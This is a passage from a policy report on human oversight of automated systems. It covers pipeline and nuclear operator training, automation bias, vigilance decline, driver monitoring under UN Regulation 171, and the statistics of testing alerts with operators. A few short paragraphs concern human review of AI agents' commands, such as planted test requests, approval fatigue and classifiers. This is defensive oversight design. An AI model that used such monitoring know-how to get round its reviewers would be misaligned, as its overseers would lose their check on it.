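- the controllers' duties to communicate in an emergency
- a working knowledge of the pipeline, especially of how it behaves as something goes wrong
- a chance to review the procedures for rarely used setups before using them
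- team exercises with the other people who would work with the controllers in an emergency

Companies must also work the lessons of their own accidents and operating experience into the training.

This list covers what controllers must learn but not how well they must learn it. It sets no pass mark and no interval after which each controller must practise again, so a company might comply by discussing an old incident whose answer everybody knows. A tabletop exercise also doesn't test whether controllers notice the alarm, because the trainer reads it out. A simulator can present the alarm among fifty others. A company that can't afford one could replay the log of its worst alarm flood at the original speed and stop it every few minutes to ask controllers what they think is happening.

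### The spill at Marshall, Michigan

On the evening of 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured in a wetland near Marshall while controllers in Edmonton were carrying out a planned shutdown. According to the NTSB's 2012 report, the company took more than 17 hours to recognise the rupture, although its leak detection software had given repeated alarms.

Control room staff attributed those alarms to column separation, a gap of vapour that can form in the oil when pipeline pressure drops. This was plausible because a shutdown can cause such a gap. The remedy is to pump in more oil, so staff restarted the line twice the next morning. Those two restarts released 81% of the 843,000 gallons (about 3.2 million litres) that escaped. Staff abandoned the explanation only after an employee of a local gas company found oil on the ground and called them.

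Enbridge's procedure should have prevented this, because it required controllers to shut the line down if they couldn't clear a column separation within ten minutes. The controllers exceeded that limit during the restarts. The NTSB listed inadequate training of control centre staff among the causes of the spill's severity, and found that Enbridge had not trained them to perform as a team. Three successive shifts dealt with the alarms, and each largely accepted the explanation it inherited.

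A controller who practises one fault at a time learns to match each alarm to a familiar cause, and at Marshall that habit led to the wrong diagnosis. A useful exercise would give the team readings that fit both a harmless cause and a dangerous one, and have them work out what further evidence would distinguish the two. For example, pumping in enough oil will fill a vapour gap but not a ruptured pipe. The exercise should also include a shift change, so that the incoming controller has to question a colleague's diagnosis.

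PHMSA had published the pipeline rule seven months before the Marshall spill, but companies had until August 2012 to put its training procedures into practice. After the spill, the NTSB recommended that PHMSA also require team exercises. PHMSA added that requirement in January 2017, and companies had to comply by January 2018.

### Licences for nuclear operators

The rules for US nuclear power plants go much further, because the regulator decides who is competent. Part 55 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations requires anyone who operates a reactor's controls to hold a personal licence. Getting one requires passing a written examination and an operating test, which includes identifying the plant's alarms and taking the right corrective action.

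| | Pipeline control room rule | Nuclear operator licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges competence | The company | The regulator, before it issues the licence |
| Form of practice | Simulator or tabletop | Simulator or the plant itself |
| Repeat training | Yearly review of the programme, but no interval for each person | A cycle of at most 24 months with a written examination, and an operating test every year |
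| Minimum time at the controls | None | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter |
| Expiry | None | After six years |

An operator who works too few shifts must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before taking the controls again. Other industries could easily adopt this rule, because it needs no examiners and an inspector can check compliance from the staff rota. It would apply, for example, to a manager who fills in at a control desk twice a year.

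Licensed operators may not have been trained in the right things. The operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania held licences in March 1979, when a stuck valve let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that their simulator training had not prepared them for accidents with several failures, and that the simulator could not reproduce the conditions they faced.

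Licensing is also expensive for both the regulator and the companies. It suits jobs with few operators, each of whom could cause a disaster. For most control rooms, a cheaper arrangement would have the company examine its own operators, require every operator to pass each year, and let the inspector set some of the test scenarios.

### Training people to doubt the system

Operators have to learn when to distrust a system as well as how to respond to it. The EU AI Act asks providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but experiments only partly support the assumption that a lecture on the subject is enough.

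Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flights and trained some participants about automation bias. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Crews did no better than individuals on either kind, which weakens the case for any rule that relies on a second person to catch errors, such as the AI Act's requirement for two people to confirm a biometric match.

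Letting operators experience an aid's failures during training seems to work better than warning them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The sample was small, and more thorough checking doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the field and concluded that experts are as prone to automation bias as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

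These findings are compatible if training reduces the bias without removing it. A rule can therefore require that training include cases in which the system is wrong, since this is inexpensive and probably helps. But a company should not be able to claim that training ensures its staff will catch the system's silent failures. Training had no effect on that kind of error in the experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, so the company still needs a second sensor or another independent way to detect these failures.

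### Skills that people rarely use

The better a system works, the less often its operator practises taking over from it. Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined earlier studies of unused skills and found that average performance fell by 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If performance follows a bell curve, the typical person would by then do better than only about 8% of people did straight after training. Skills that depend on thinking faded more than physical ones.

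Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the mental work that the automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Training time should therefore go mainly to diagnosis, although people usually worry about losing the ability to steer or fly by hand.

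The form of the practice matters too. In an earlier study, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots abnormal events in a simulator. When the events came in the way that pilots knew from their training, the pilots responded correctly and much alike. When the same kinds of event came unexpectedly, the responses were worse and varied greatly from pilot to pilot. A yearly drill with a fixed script may mostly teach people the script. A clause could deal with both problems:

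> At least once a year, each operator must respond in a realistic exercise to every alert that the company counts as a safeguard. The operator must not know the scenario in advance. Some scenarios must combine failures, and some must include a wrong reading or a missing alert. An operator who responds wrongly must practise and pass an exercise before returning to the task.

A site with 200 safeguard alarms could not rehearse each one with every operator every year. It would have to count fewer alarms as safeguards or add automatic protection, which is probably the right outcome.

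### Why attention declines

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a clock-like device and published the results in 1948. The device's pointer moved one step every second but occasionally jumped two, and the watcher had to press a key at each double jump. These jumps occurred 12 times in every half-hour, or about once in every 150 movements. Watchers missed roughly one in six in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour of the two-hour session.

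Mackworth also found two ways to prevent the decline. People kept up their initial performance if they watched for half an hour and then rested for half an hour, or if they heard after each signal whether they had caught it. A rule can limit how long anyone watches a quiet screen without a break, separately from the length of the shift, and can require practice signals with immediate feedback. Airports already give baggage screeners this kind of practice. Software inserts pictures of weapons into some X-ray images and then tells the screener that the threat was artificial.

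Something similar could help the people who approve the actions of AI agents. In Anthropic's study, testers became less likely to reject a dangerous command as a session went on. A deployer could plant a harmful-looking request now and then, block it whatever the reviewer decides, and tell the reviewer at once if they approved it. The planted requests would have to be rare and varied, or reviewers would learn to recognise them and still miss the real dangers.

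Part of the decline happens because watchers learn that signals are rare and start to want stronger evidence before they report one. Planted signals help with this by making signals less rare. Watching is also hard work. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed studies in which people watched for rare signals and then rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, and the ratings were high. A company that measures workload only by counting alarms and phone calls would record those hours as nearly idle.

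Drivers who supervise a car that steers itself face the same difficulty. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), a review by the international standards body, reports that people's ability to spot a rare visual target during partly automated driving can decline in as little as 15 minutes. Among 16 Tesla drivers in ordinary use, glances downwards and at the centre screen rose by 18% immediately after they switched the system on, and hands-off driving by 32%. Drivers also tend to switch such systems on when they feel drowsy, and the monotony then makes them drowsier.

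Drivers may become less alert as their car needs correcting less often, so improving the system may make them worse backups. The net effect on safety could still be good, though ISO points out that studies of crash records and insurance data have found no effect of these systems in either direction.

### The attention checks in UN Regulation 171

Regulation 157, which sets rules for takeover requests, covers cars whose drivers may stop watching the road. Regulation 171 covers the much more common cars that steer and control their speed while the driver remains responsible and must keep watching. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes both. The original version of the second, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), took effect in September 2024. It requires the car to monitor the driver, since drivers are bad at keeping watch.

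The system may switch on only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car can monitor them. It must then check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether their eyes are on something relevant to driving. The manufacturer defines the relevant areas, but the dashboard and instrument panel never count. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, proposed this exclusion because it feared that drivers could otherwise look at apps on the central screen without any warning.

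If the driver looks away at more than 10 km/h, the following deadlines apply:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road, with a visual signal and normally also a sound or vibration | 181 m |
| 8 seconds | Made the request more intense, always with sound or vibration | 289 m |
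| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take over immediately, without assistance | 469 m |
| 18 seconds | Started to bring the car to a safe stop | 650 m |

A car may act sooner or skip stages. The deadlines are longer when the driver's hands are off the wheel. The car must ask the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if it can tell that the driver is looking at the road. It must add a sound or vibration within another ten seconds and begin to stop within ten more. A driver who watches the road with both hands off the wheel could therefore travel for 30 seconds, or about 1.1 kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop.

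If a car has a feature that proposes lane changes, it must be able to change lanes on a motorway when it stops by itself, to reach a slower lane or the hard shoulder. If a driver's inattention leads to more than one of these stops, the system must stay off until the car is next started.

The earlier rules were much weaker. According to *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024), they required the system to check only for hands on the wheel, allowed 15 seconds before the first warning, and let the system switch itself off after a minute. In some cars, drivers could defeat the check by hanging a weight on the wheel. Switching off was also a poor fallback, since a driver who has ignored a minute of warnings may be asleep.

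Mütze, who works for ETSC, still thinks five seconds is too long. He cites a 2006 study of ordinary driving in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He would have preferred a limit of 3.5 seconds, or ideally two. The EU's rule on distraction warnings already sets 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. A two-second limit would trigger many warnings during harmless glances, and drivers might learn to ignore them, as nurses do with alarms from bedside monitors. The 3.5-second limit seems a better compromise, especially as carmakers in Europe already have to build systems that meet it.

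Another weakness is that the car can treat a driver as attentive again after a 0.2-second glance at the road. A driver who repeatedly looked at a phone for 4.9 seconds and then glanced up for 0.2 seconds could spend 96% of the time on the phone without reaching the five-second limit. The regulation requires manufacturers to have a strategy against repeated glances and suggests requiring a longer look before the timer resets, but doesn't specify a duration. An approval authority should ask for a test of this exact pattern of glances.

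### What the amendments change

Since 2024 the forum has widened what these cars may do in two stages, which it calls series of amendments.

| Version | Driver's hands off the wheel | Manoeuvres the car begins on its own initiative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original (2024) | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| 01 series (2025) | Allowed on motorways | On motorways, if the hands stay on the wheel |
| 02 series (adopted June 2026) | Allowed on motorways | On motorways with hands off, on other roads with hands on |

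The 01 series has applied since 26 September 2025, according to the United Nations (2025). Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), the driver must have time to reject any of the new manoeuvres, such as a lane change, and the car may not begin one within seven seconds of asking the driver to look at the road.

UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of the 02 series. Like Regulation 185, the 02 series is unlikely to apply before early 2027. It also changes the monitoring and warning requirements, so a manufacturer has to check every deadline above against the version under which it seeks approval. The working group has been discussing whether to extend hands-off driving to "highway-like roads". Norway's expert asked what the safety benefit would be, and the group's task force is pausing its work until it receives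 feedback from practical use of the regulation, according to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

ETSC's *Briefing* (2026) objects that a driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else, particularly if the car seems to be coping. It adds that at a roundabout or pedestrian crossing, a driver whose foot is not already on the brake may have almost no chance to correct the car. The arrangement depends more on human supervision as the car does more, and the driver remains legally responsible throughout. Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone.

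According to the introduction to Regulation 171, monitoring systems can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the task. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would add an assessment of changes in gaze direction to the clause on drivers who have given no input for a long time. This is sensible because attentive drivers check their mirrors, and simulator studies link fewer mirror glances to mental distraction. But the assessment would still measure eye movements, which a daydreaming driver can also make.

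Regulators mostly reply that monitoring, though imperfect, makes these systems safer than the ones already on the road. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave this answer after approving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which allows hands-off driving, for use in the Netherlands. RDW had examined the system for more than a year and a half on a test track and on public roads. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel, and a driver who is repeatedly inattentive is temporarily locked out of the system. RDW says this strict, continuous monitoring makes the system safer than other driver assistance, and that using the system correctly contributes to road safety.

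The word "correctly" is the weak point in that answer, because the dispute is about how many drivers will keep supervising properly after months of uneventful trips. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), a letter sent in April, singles out the same statement and argues that the system appears to go beyond even the 02 series. EU countries may vote on wider approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

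Tesla usually responds with a safety report in which its cars travel several times further between crashes with the system on than the average American car does. The comparison shows little because drivers mostly use such systems on motorways, where all cars crash less often per kilometre.

Before the UN working group extended Regulation 171, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), the chair of the task force answered that each series of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. This explains why the group wrote the amendments, but not whether anyone had the evidence. A better procedure would require data from the previous stage before each extension.

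### How drivers adapt to reminders

Victor and colleagues (2018) studied attention reminders on a test track. People drove for about 30 minutes in a car that steered itself very reliably, then encountered an obstacle, such as a stationary car, that it would not avoid. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Afterwards, drivers said they had trusted the car to deal with it. Telling drivers beforehand about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it did not prevent the crashes either.

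These drivers saw the hazard but expected the car to handle it, because it had driven faultlessly for half an hour. They realised their mistake too late. Attention checks cannot detect a wrong expectation. Letting drivers experience a harmless failure early on might help, as the process plant experiment suggests. For instance, the car could deliberately fail to slow for a foam obstacle during a short supervised drive, though nobody seems likely to offer that to every buyer.

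Over longer periods, drivers learn how the reminders work. In a 2024 study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot drove a car equipped with it for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with the system on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. Only 16 reminders escalated beyond the first stage, which is an excellent record judged by response rates alone.

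But as the weeks passed, the drivers more often looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things around the time of each reminder, and they took their hands off again sooner after it ended. They had learned how much attention the system required and gave it that much. The study had 14 participants, too few to show how common this is. Autopilot's checks at the time also depended largely on small movements of the steering wheel. The US recall of Autopilot in December 2023 concerned the same weakness. Mütze describes another study in which drivers became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone the longer they had used assisted driving.

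Regulation 171 requires the system to lock a driver out after more than one automatic stop. Drivers like those in the IIHS study would seldom or never trigger this penalty, because a driver who answers every first reminder never causes a stop. The rule should also count first reminders. If a driver needs, say, ten in an hour, the car could end assistance at the next safe opportunity and keep it off for the rest of the journey. Drivers would then have a reason to avoid reminders instead of just answering them, although some would be annoyed enough to try to fool the camera.

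### Users who cannot be made to train

A pipeline company can take an untrained controller off the desk, but a carmaker can't stop an untrained customer from driving the car, lending it or selling it. According to its introduction, Regulation 171 sets no requirements for drivers and can't guarantee that they will read or understand the material they receive. It requires manufacturers to provide clear, free information about the system's limits, its warnings and how to override it, and prohibits them from describing the system in a way that misleads customers about what it can do.

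The 01 series goes slightly further for cars that begin manoeuvres on their own. While stationary, the car must ask the driver at least once a month to confirm that they have read and understood this material. The interval can be three months if the car can tell its users apart, and a car that recognises a driver who has already confirmed need not ask again. This creates a record of consent more than it informs drivers. Users of Claude Code accepted nearly all of its permission prompts, and a driver who wants to leave a car park has even less reason to read before pressing "yes". After a crash, the manufacturer could also use the record against the driver as proof that they knew the risks.

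Short lessons given when drivers need them would probably teach more. The first time the driver switches the system on, the car could demonstrate each warning and have the driver practise taking over on an empty stretch of road. It could repeat this after a long gap in use, and explain after each failure what it could not recognise. Some drivers will skip or forget these lessons too, so the lessons can only supplement the other protections.

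The same limit applies to AI agents that people install at home or buy with a personal subscription. An employer can require staff to practise rejecting dangerous requests, but a provider can't require it of a customer who wants help with a tax return. A rule should therefore treat the two situations differently:

A provider may count training as a safeguard only where a deployer can require operators to complete it and can remove those who have not. Otherwise, the provider must show that its alerts work for people with no instruction beyond what the product gives them during use.

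## Testing alerts with operators before approval

The best evidence that alerts work, for both trained staff and untrained customers, comes from watching people respond to them before the regulator approves the system.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments as ways to test compliance with the human oversight duties in the EU AI Act. A checklist is much cheaper than an experiment. An auditor might use one to ask whether the overseer knows about automation bias and has had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers record which wrong outputs they catch and whether they intervene when they should.

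| Question | Can a checklist answer it? | Can an experiment answer it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the alert exist, in the right colour and with a sound? | Yes, in minutes | Yes, but at needless cost |
| Has the company assigned somebody to the night shift? | Yes | No |
| Do busy operators notice the alert? | No | Yes, in the conditions tested |
| Do they choose the right action in time? | No | Yes, in the conditions tested |
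| Will they still do so in three years? | No | No |

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist often gives a clear result even when the alerts are bad. An auditor of the 737 MAX could have ticked off a stick shaker, alerts for disagreeing instruments and a written procedure for a runaway stabiliser. A better rule would require a company to run the experiment whenever its own safety case counts an operator's response as protection against serious harm.

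### What counts as effective

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, but Langer and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard for this. Without one, almost any arrangement could pass, and a company could defend whatever it had built as the best available. The uncertainty would be hardest for small companies without a compliance department.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the system together perform better than either would alone.

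This definition implies a comparison that most tests leave out. If operators stop the flow into the storage tank as often with the alarm switched off, the alarm adds nothing. If an automatic valve does better than the operator, the company should rely on the valve. Anthropic made such a comparison when it tested Claude Code and found that a person's approval added almost nothing beyond the classifier.

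Serious harm is too rare to count in a test, so researchers have to measure a substitute. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on such measures and on artificial tasks. This criticism, like Green's objection, is weaker for alerts that have a correct response, such as closing a valve in time, than for judgments about hiring, where the tester has no correct answer to compare against.

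### The FAA's guidance on showing compliance

Advisory Circular 25.1322-1, the FAA's guidance on the aircraft rule, recommends that the maker start with a certification plan that sets out how it will show compliance and how it will track and resolve problems. It also recommends that the maker involve the FAA early, while the two can still discuss which conditions deserve an alert.

The maker then evaluates the alerting system and reports the results. This evaluation can contribute to approval but isn't sufficient by itself, because the FAA may not be present and the maker may evaluate a version that differs from the final design. The evaluation should cover workload, possible errors and confusion, the controls for silencing alerts, and failures of the alerting system. The maker has to evaluate alerts alone and in combination, throughout the relevant phases of flight.

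Pilots can do much of this testing in a simulator that the FAA has validated. The more the approval will rest on the result (the "certification credit" the maker wants), the more realistic the simulator should be. A desktop mock-up may be enough to compare two wordings of an alert, but showing that crews can handle an engine fire requires a realistic flight deck. Some elements may need testing in the aircraft itself. The pilots should be a representative group with varied backgrounds.

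The FAA's *Demonstrating Compliance for Alerts* (2013), a collection of guidance, adds that compliance tests should use production-quality hardware in darkness, bright light and shafts of sunlight. According to an older policy memo in the collection, makers typically show compliance by describing each warning, caution and advisory light. This is close to a checklist, which helps explain Mumaw's complaint that reviewers value the mere presence of an alert.

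The paragraph does not specify how many pilots to test, what share must respond correctly, or whether they may know beforehand what will happen. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) begins to fill one of these gaps by giving companies a method for choosing representative pilots. A regulator could adopt such a method, but should first check how much it lets manufacturers use their own pilots.

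Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX's MCAS software were badly designed because they left out the alerts that would accompany a wrong activation. Partly because of these tests, Boeing classified a wrong activation as a "major" hazard, which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". According to the NTSB, such classifications determine the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training, so an optimistic assumption about how pilots would respond also weakened the requirements for the software. In 2019 the NTSB recommended more robust methods of validating such assumptions.

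### Running the test

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a much fuller procedure in NUREG-0711, the manual its staff use to review control rooms. The current edition dates from 2012. In the commission's latest interface guidelines, O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) still refer readers to it for detailed review procedures. One stage, integrated system validation, tests the equipment, software, procedures and staff together. Most of this stage would work equally well for a refinery, a remote supervision centre or a team that oversees AI agents.

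Test participants should be the people who will do the job. The NRC calls for licensed operators, since trainers and engineers know the system too well, and for a sample that reflects the operators' range of experience, age and qualifications. It excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews picked because they perform well. The test should include the smallest crew the company would put on shift. Alerts in a car should be tested with ordinary buyers, including some who have never opened the manual.

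**Scenarios.** NUREG-0711 warns test designers against favoring events that are easy to simulate or likely to go well, and against using too many textbook accidents that fit the written procedures. It asks for high workload, sudden bursts of signals after a quiet period, night work, and failures of sensors and displays. In one of its examples, a tube ruptures inside a reactor's steam generator while the radiation monitors that would normally reveal the leak are broken. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes, so operators have to diagnose the problem from their knowledge of the plant.

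A company can build such combinations by starting with a single fault and tracing every signal it would produce. For the storage tank, a power dip might make the pump run at double speed, freeze the level gauge and set off 40 unrelated alarms, and the test should present all of these together. Some scenarios should include a wrong recommendation from the system, to test for automation bias, which is also a heading in the draft European standard. Others should require no action, because an operator who shuts the plant down at every alarm would otherwise get a perfect score.

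NUREG-0711 calls for a simulator with the complete set of displays and controls, including those the scenario doesn't need, because operators have to find the right one among them. Information should arrive with the same delays as in the real plant, and the room should have the same light and noise.

The company should set the pass criteria before anyone takes part in the test. The NRC refuses a test plan that leaves the detailed method for later, and expects complete scenarios, measures and criteria. However, an applicant may submit finished results without first submitting a plan. A stricter rule would require the plan first, because a company that has seen its results can choose criteria that they meet.

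NUREG-0711 lists four possible bases for a criterion: an engineering requirement, the performance of one existing system, the performance of many earlier systems, or expert judgment. An engineering requirement is best for alerts, because the time budget supplies it. A comparison with an existing system is easier but could approve a new alert for being as bad as the old one. For the tank, the criteria might look like this:

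| Measure | How to record it | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Time until the operator first looks at, mentions or acknowledges the alarm | Diagnostic |
| Correct diagnosis | Operator's explanation straight after the scenario, checked against the true fault | Pass or fail |
| Response time | Time until the operator commands the valve to close, which must be under five minutes | Pass or fail |
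| Workload | Task times and the NASA-TLX questionnaire, compared with the current display | Diagnostic |
| Unnecessary interventions | Share of harmless scenarios in which the operator stops the filling | Pass or fail |

The NRC also distinguishes pass-or-fail measures, which determine whether the design is acceptable, from diagnostic measures, which help explain the result. The five-minute limit leaves a margin, because the shortest time budget for this tank is seven minutes. NUREG-0711 calls for a margin of error because real performance may vary more than performance in the test. Testers should wait until the scenario ends to ask operators what is happening, since asking "What do you make of the tank level?" partway through would reveal the answer.

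When an operator fails a test, the tester needs to know why. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an overseer needs access to the relevant information, the power to change what the system does, and enough self-control to use that power. The tester can check which of these was missing. If the operator never saw the level reading, the display needs work. If they saw it but the valve command was four screens away, the controls need work. An operator who saw the reading and had the command within easy reach but still waited may have been tired, or afraid of being blamed for stopping production.

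Testers can influence the result without meaning to, by glancing at the right screen or using a helpful tone of voice. Participants may also want the new system to succeed, try to please the testers, guess what the test is for, or try harder because they are being watched. NUREG-0711 addresses this with standard written briefings, scripted replies for anyone who plays a colleague on the telephone, and training for the testers. Participants should get the same training as ordinary staff until their performance is stable, but should not practice on the test scenarios. A trial run with other people should come before the test, to find faults in it.

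The NRC expects the applicant to resolve every failure on a pass-or-fail measure before the design is accepted, and generally to check each repair with the method that found the problem. People who did not do the original analysis should verify it. The applicant also has to record the limits of the test, such as the absence of conflict between safety and production in a simulator. Shutting down a simulator loses no money, whereas managers at the Toledo refinery kept the crude unit running through an alarm flood.

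### How many people to test

The calculation is short if the test allows no failures. Suppose operators respond correctly with probability R. The chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is R multiplied by itself *n* times, or R^n. To have confidence C that the true success rate is above R, the tester needs enough trials to push that chance down to 1 − C:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing a 95% success rate with 95% confidence takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4 trials without a failure, which rounds up to 59. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, calls the formula the success run theorem. If operators really succeeded only 95% of the time, they would get through 59 trials without a failure in fewer than 1 in 20 tests.

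Showing a 99% success rate with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. According to Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*, 100 successes in a row give only about 63% confidence.

A test that allows no failures is hard on good designs. If operators succeed 99% of the time, the design easily meets a 95% requirement, yet it has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a single failure. A company can avoid this by running a larger test that allows a few failures:

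| Failures allowed | Trials for a 95% success rate | Trials for a 99% success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

Every row gives 95% confidence. With 181 trials and four failures allowed, the 99% design would pass 96% of the time, while a design with a success rate of exactly 95% would pass only about 5% of the time.

The company has to choose its row of the table in advance. If it plans 59 trials, sees one failure and then decides to continue to 93, its real confidence is lower than the table shows. Repeating the whole test until the design passes is worse. A design with a true success rate of exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-trial test once, but a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A rule should therefore require companies to register each test with the regulator before it starts and to report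 every result. After a redesign, the count should start again from zero.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, so 59 responses from one person do not count as 59 trials. If one operator in ten always misreads an alert and the other nine always read it correctly, the true success rate is 90% and the alert should fail a 95% requirement, but it would pass if all 59 responses came from one of the nine.

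| Test | Chance that the flawed alert passes without a failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 operator, 59 trials | 90% |
| 10 operators, 6 trials each | 35% |
| 59 operators, 1 trial each | 0.2% |

Real people are less consistent than this, so repeated trials add some information. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the total number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike one person's results are. With ten operators, six trials each and a ρ of 0.5, the 60 trials are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. Even if all of them succeed, they support a success rate of only 84%. For the same reason, a crew that works together counts as one trial, whatever its size.

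The same operators can test several alerts. If 59 operators each respond once to ten different alerts, every alert gets 59 independent trials, as long as earlier scenarios don't give away later ones. A total of 59 successes across all ten alerts would support a claim only about their average performance, and one of the alerts could still be bad.

Many control rooms have far fewer than 59 operators. If a site has 12 and all succeed, the result supports a success rate of at least 78%. The company could add operators from other sites that use the same system, if their training and displays match. Otherwise it should claim only the success rate its test supports and make up the difference with automatic protection.

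### Participants who expect an alert

People respond faster in a test because they know that something is likely to happen. A driver who knows that a brake signal is coming can move a foot to the pedal in about 0.7 seconds. When something unexpectedly enters the road, the response takes roughly twice as long, although both figures depend on how urgent the situation is. The expectant driver has already decided what the signal means and what to do about it, and only has to detect it and move.

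An operator who has turned to other work probably loses more time than this. If the slowest 5% of forewarned participants need eight minutes to respond and surprise doubles that to 16, a time budget of 12 minutes will seem long enough in the laboratory but be too short in the control room.

Johansson and Rumar, in *Driver's brake-reaction times*, combined two groups because it is hard to surprise large numbers of people. They told 321 drivers on the open road to expect a braking signal somewhere in the next ten kilometres. They also tested five drivers repeatedly, when they expected the signal and when it surprised them. A company could use the same design, estimating from a small group how much surprise slows people down and adjusting the larger group's results accordingly. Five people would be too few for a safety-critical alert, since the adjustment applies to everyone else's results.

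A better method is to hide when the critical event will happen. Participants can work a normal shift in the simulator, with routine tasks and telephone calls, and face the event at an unpredictable point. Some sessions should contain no event, so that participants can't count on one. Testers can also describe the session as a study of something else, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, provided that participants have agreed to take part without knowing every detail and get a full explanation afterwards. Testers should never surprise a driver with a dangerous event in real traffic.

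Each participant can be properly surprised only once, because after the first emergency they will watch for the next. The main result should come from each person's first event, and later events should serve for comparing designs or practising. This means that 59 trials of a surprise response require 59 people. Participants also have to keep the scenario to themselves, or later participants will know what to expect.

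### Who pays and who runs the test

Langer and colleagues list cost as the main drawback of experiments, which need specialists to design them and interpret the results. The findings also may not carry over to another workplace. For a rough estimate of the cost, suppose each participant attends a four-hour session with two testers. Counting the participant's time, a test with 59 people would take 708 hours of staff time, and one with 299 would take 3,588. At €60 an hour, that is about €42,000 or €215,000, plus the simulator. A carmaker could easily afford the smaller sum, but a company with 20 employees might abandon the product.

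Small trials can find bad designs before a full test. If a display confuses 30% of users, a trial with ten people has a 97% chance of including at least one person it confuses. A test that allows no failures also ends at the first one, which comes on average at the fifth participant if only 80% of users respond correctly. Testers therefore need the full number of participants mainly for designs that are likely to pass.

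The regulator can also scale the effort to the risk. The NRC wrote NUREG-0711 for large water-cooled reactors, and its *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) warns that applying NUREG-0711 unchanged to small reactors could lead to reviews out of proportion to their risk. Staff now concentrate on the features of each design that matter most for safety and are likely to be difficult for people. A lighter review doesn't lower the standard for the design. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* notes that the new licensing rule still requires designs to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles".

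If less important alerts need less testing, a company may describe its alerts as unimportant to avoid testing them. Regulators would prevent this by refusing to count an untested alert as a safeguard, because the company would then have to show that the system is acceptably safe even if the operator doesn't respond. Some new reactor designs may go further and rely on no operator action at all.

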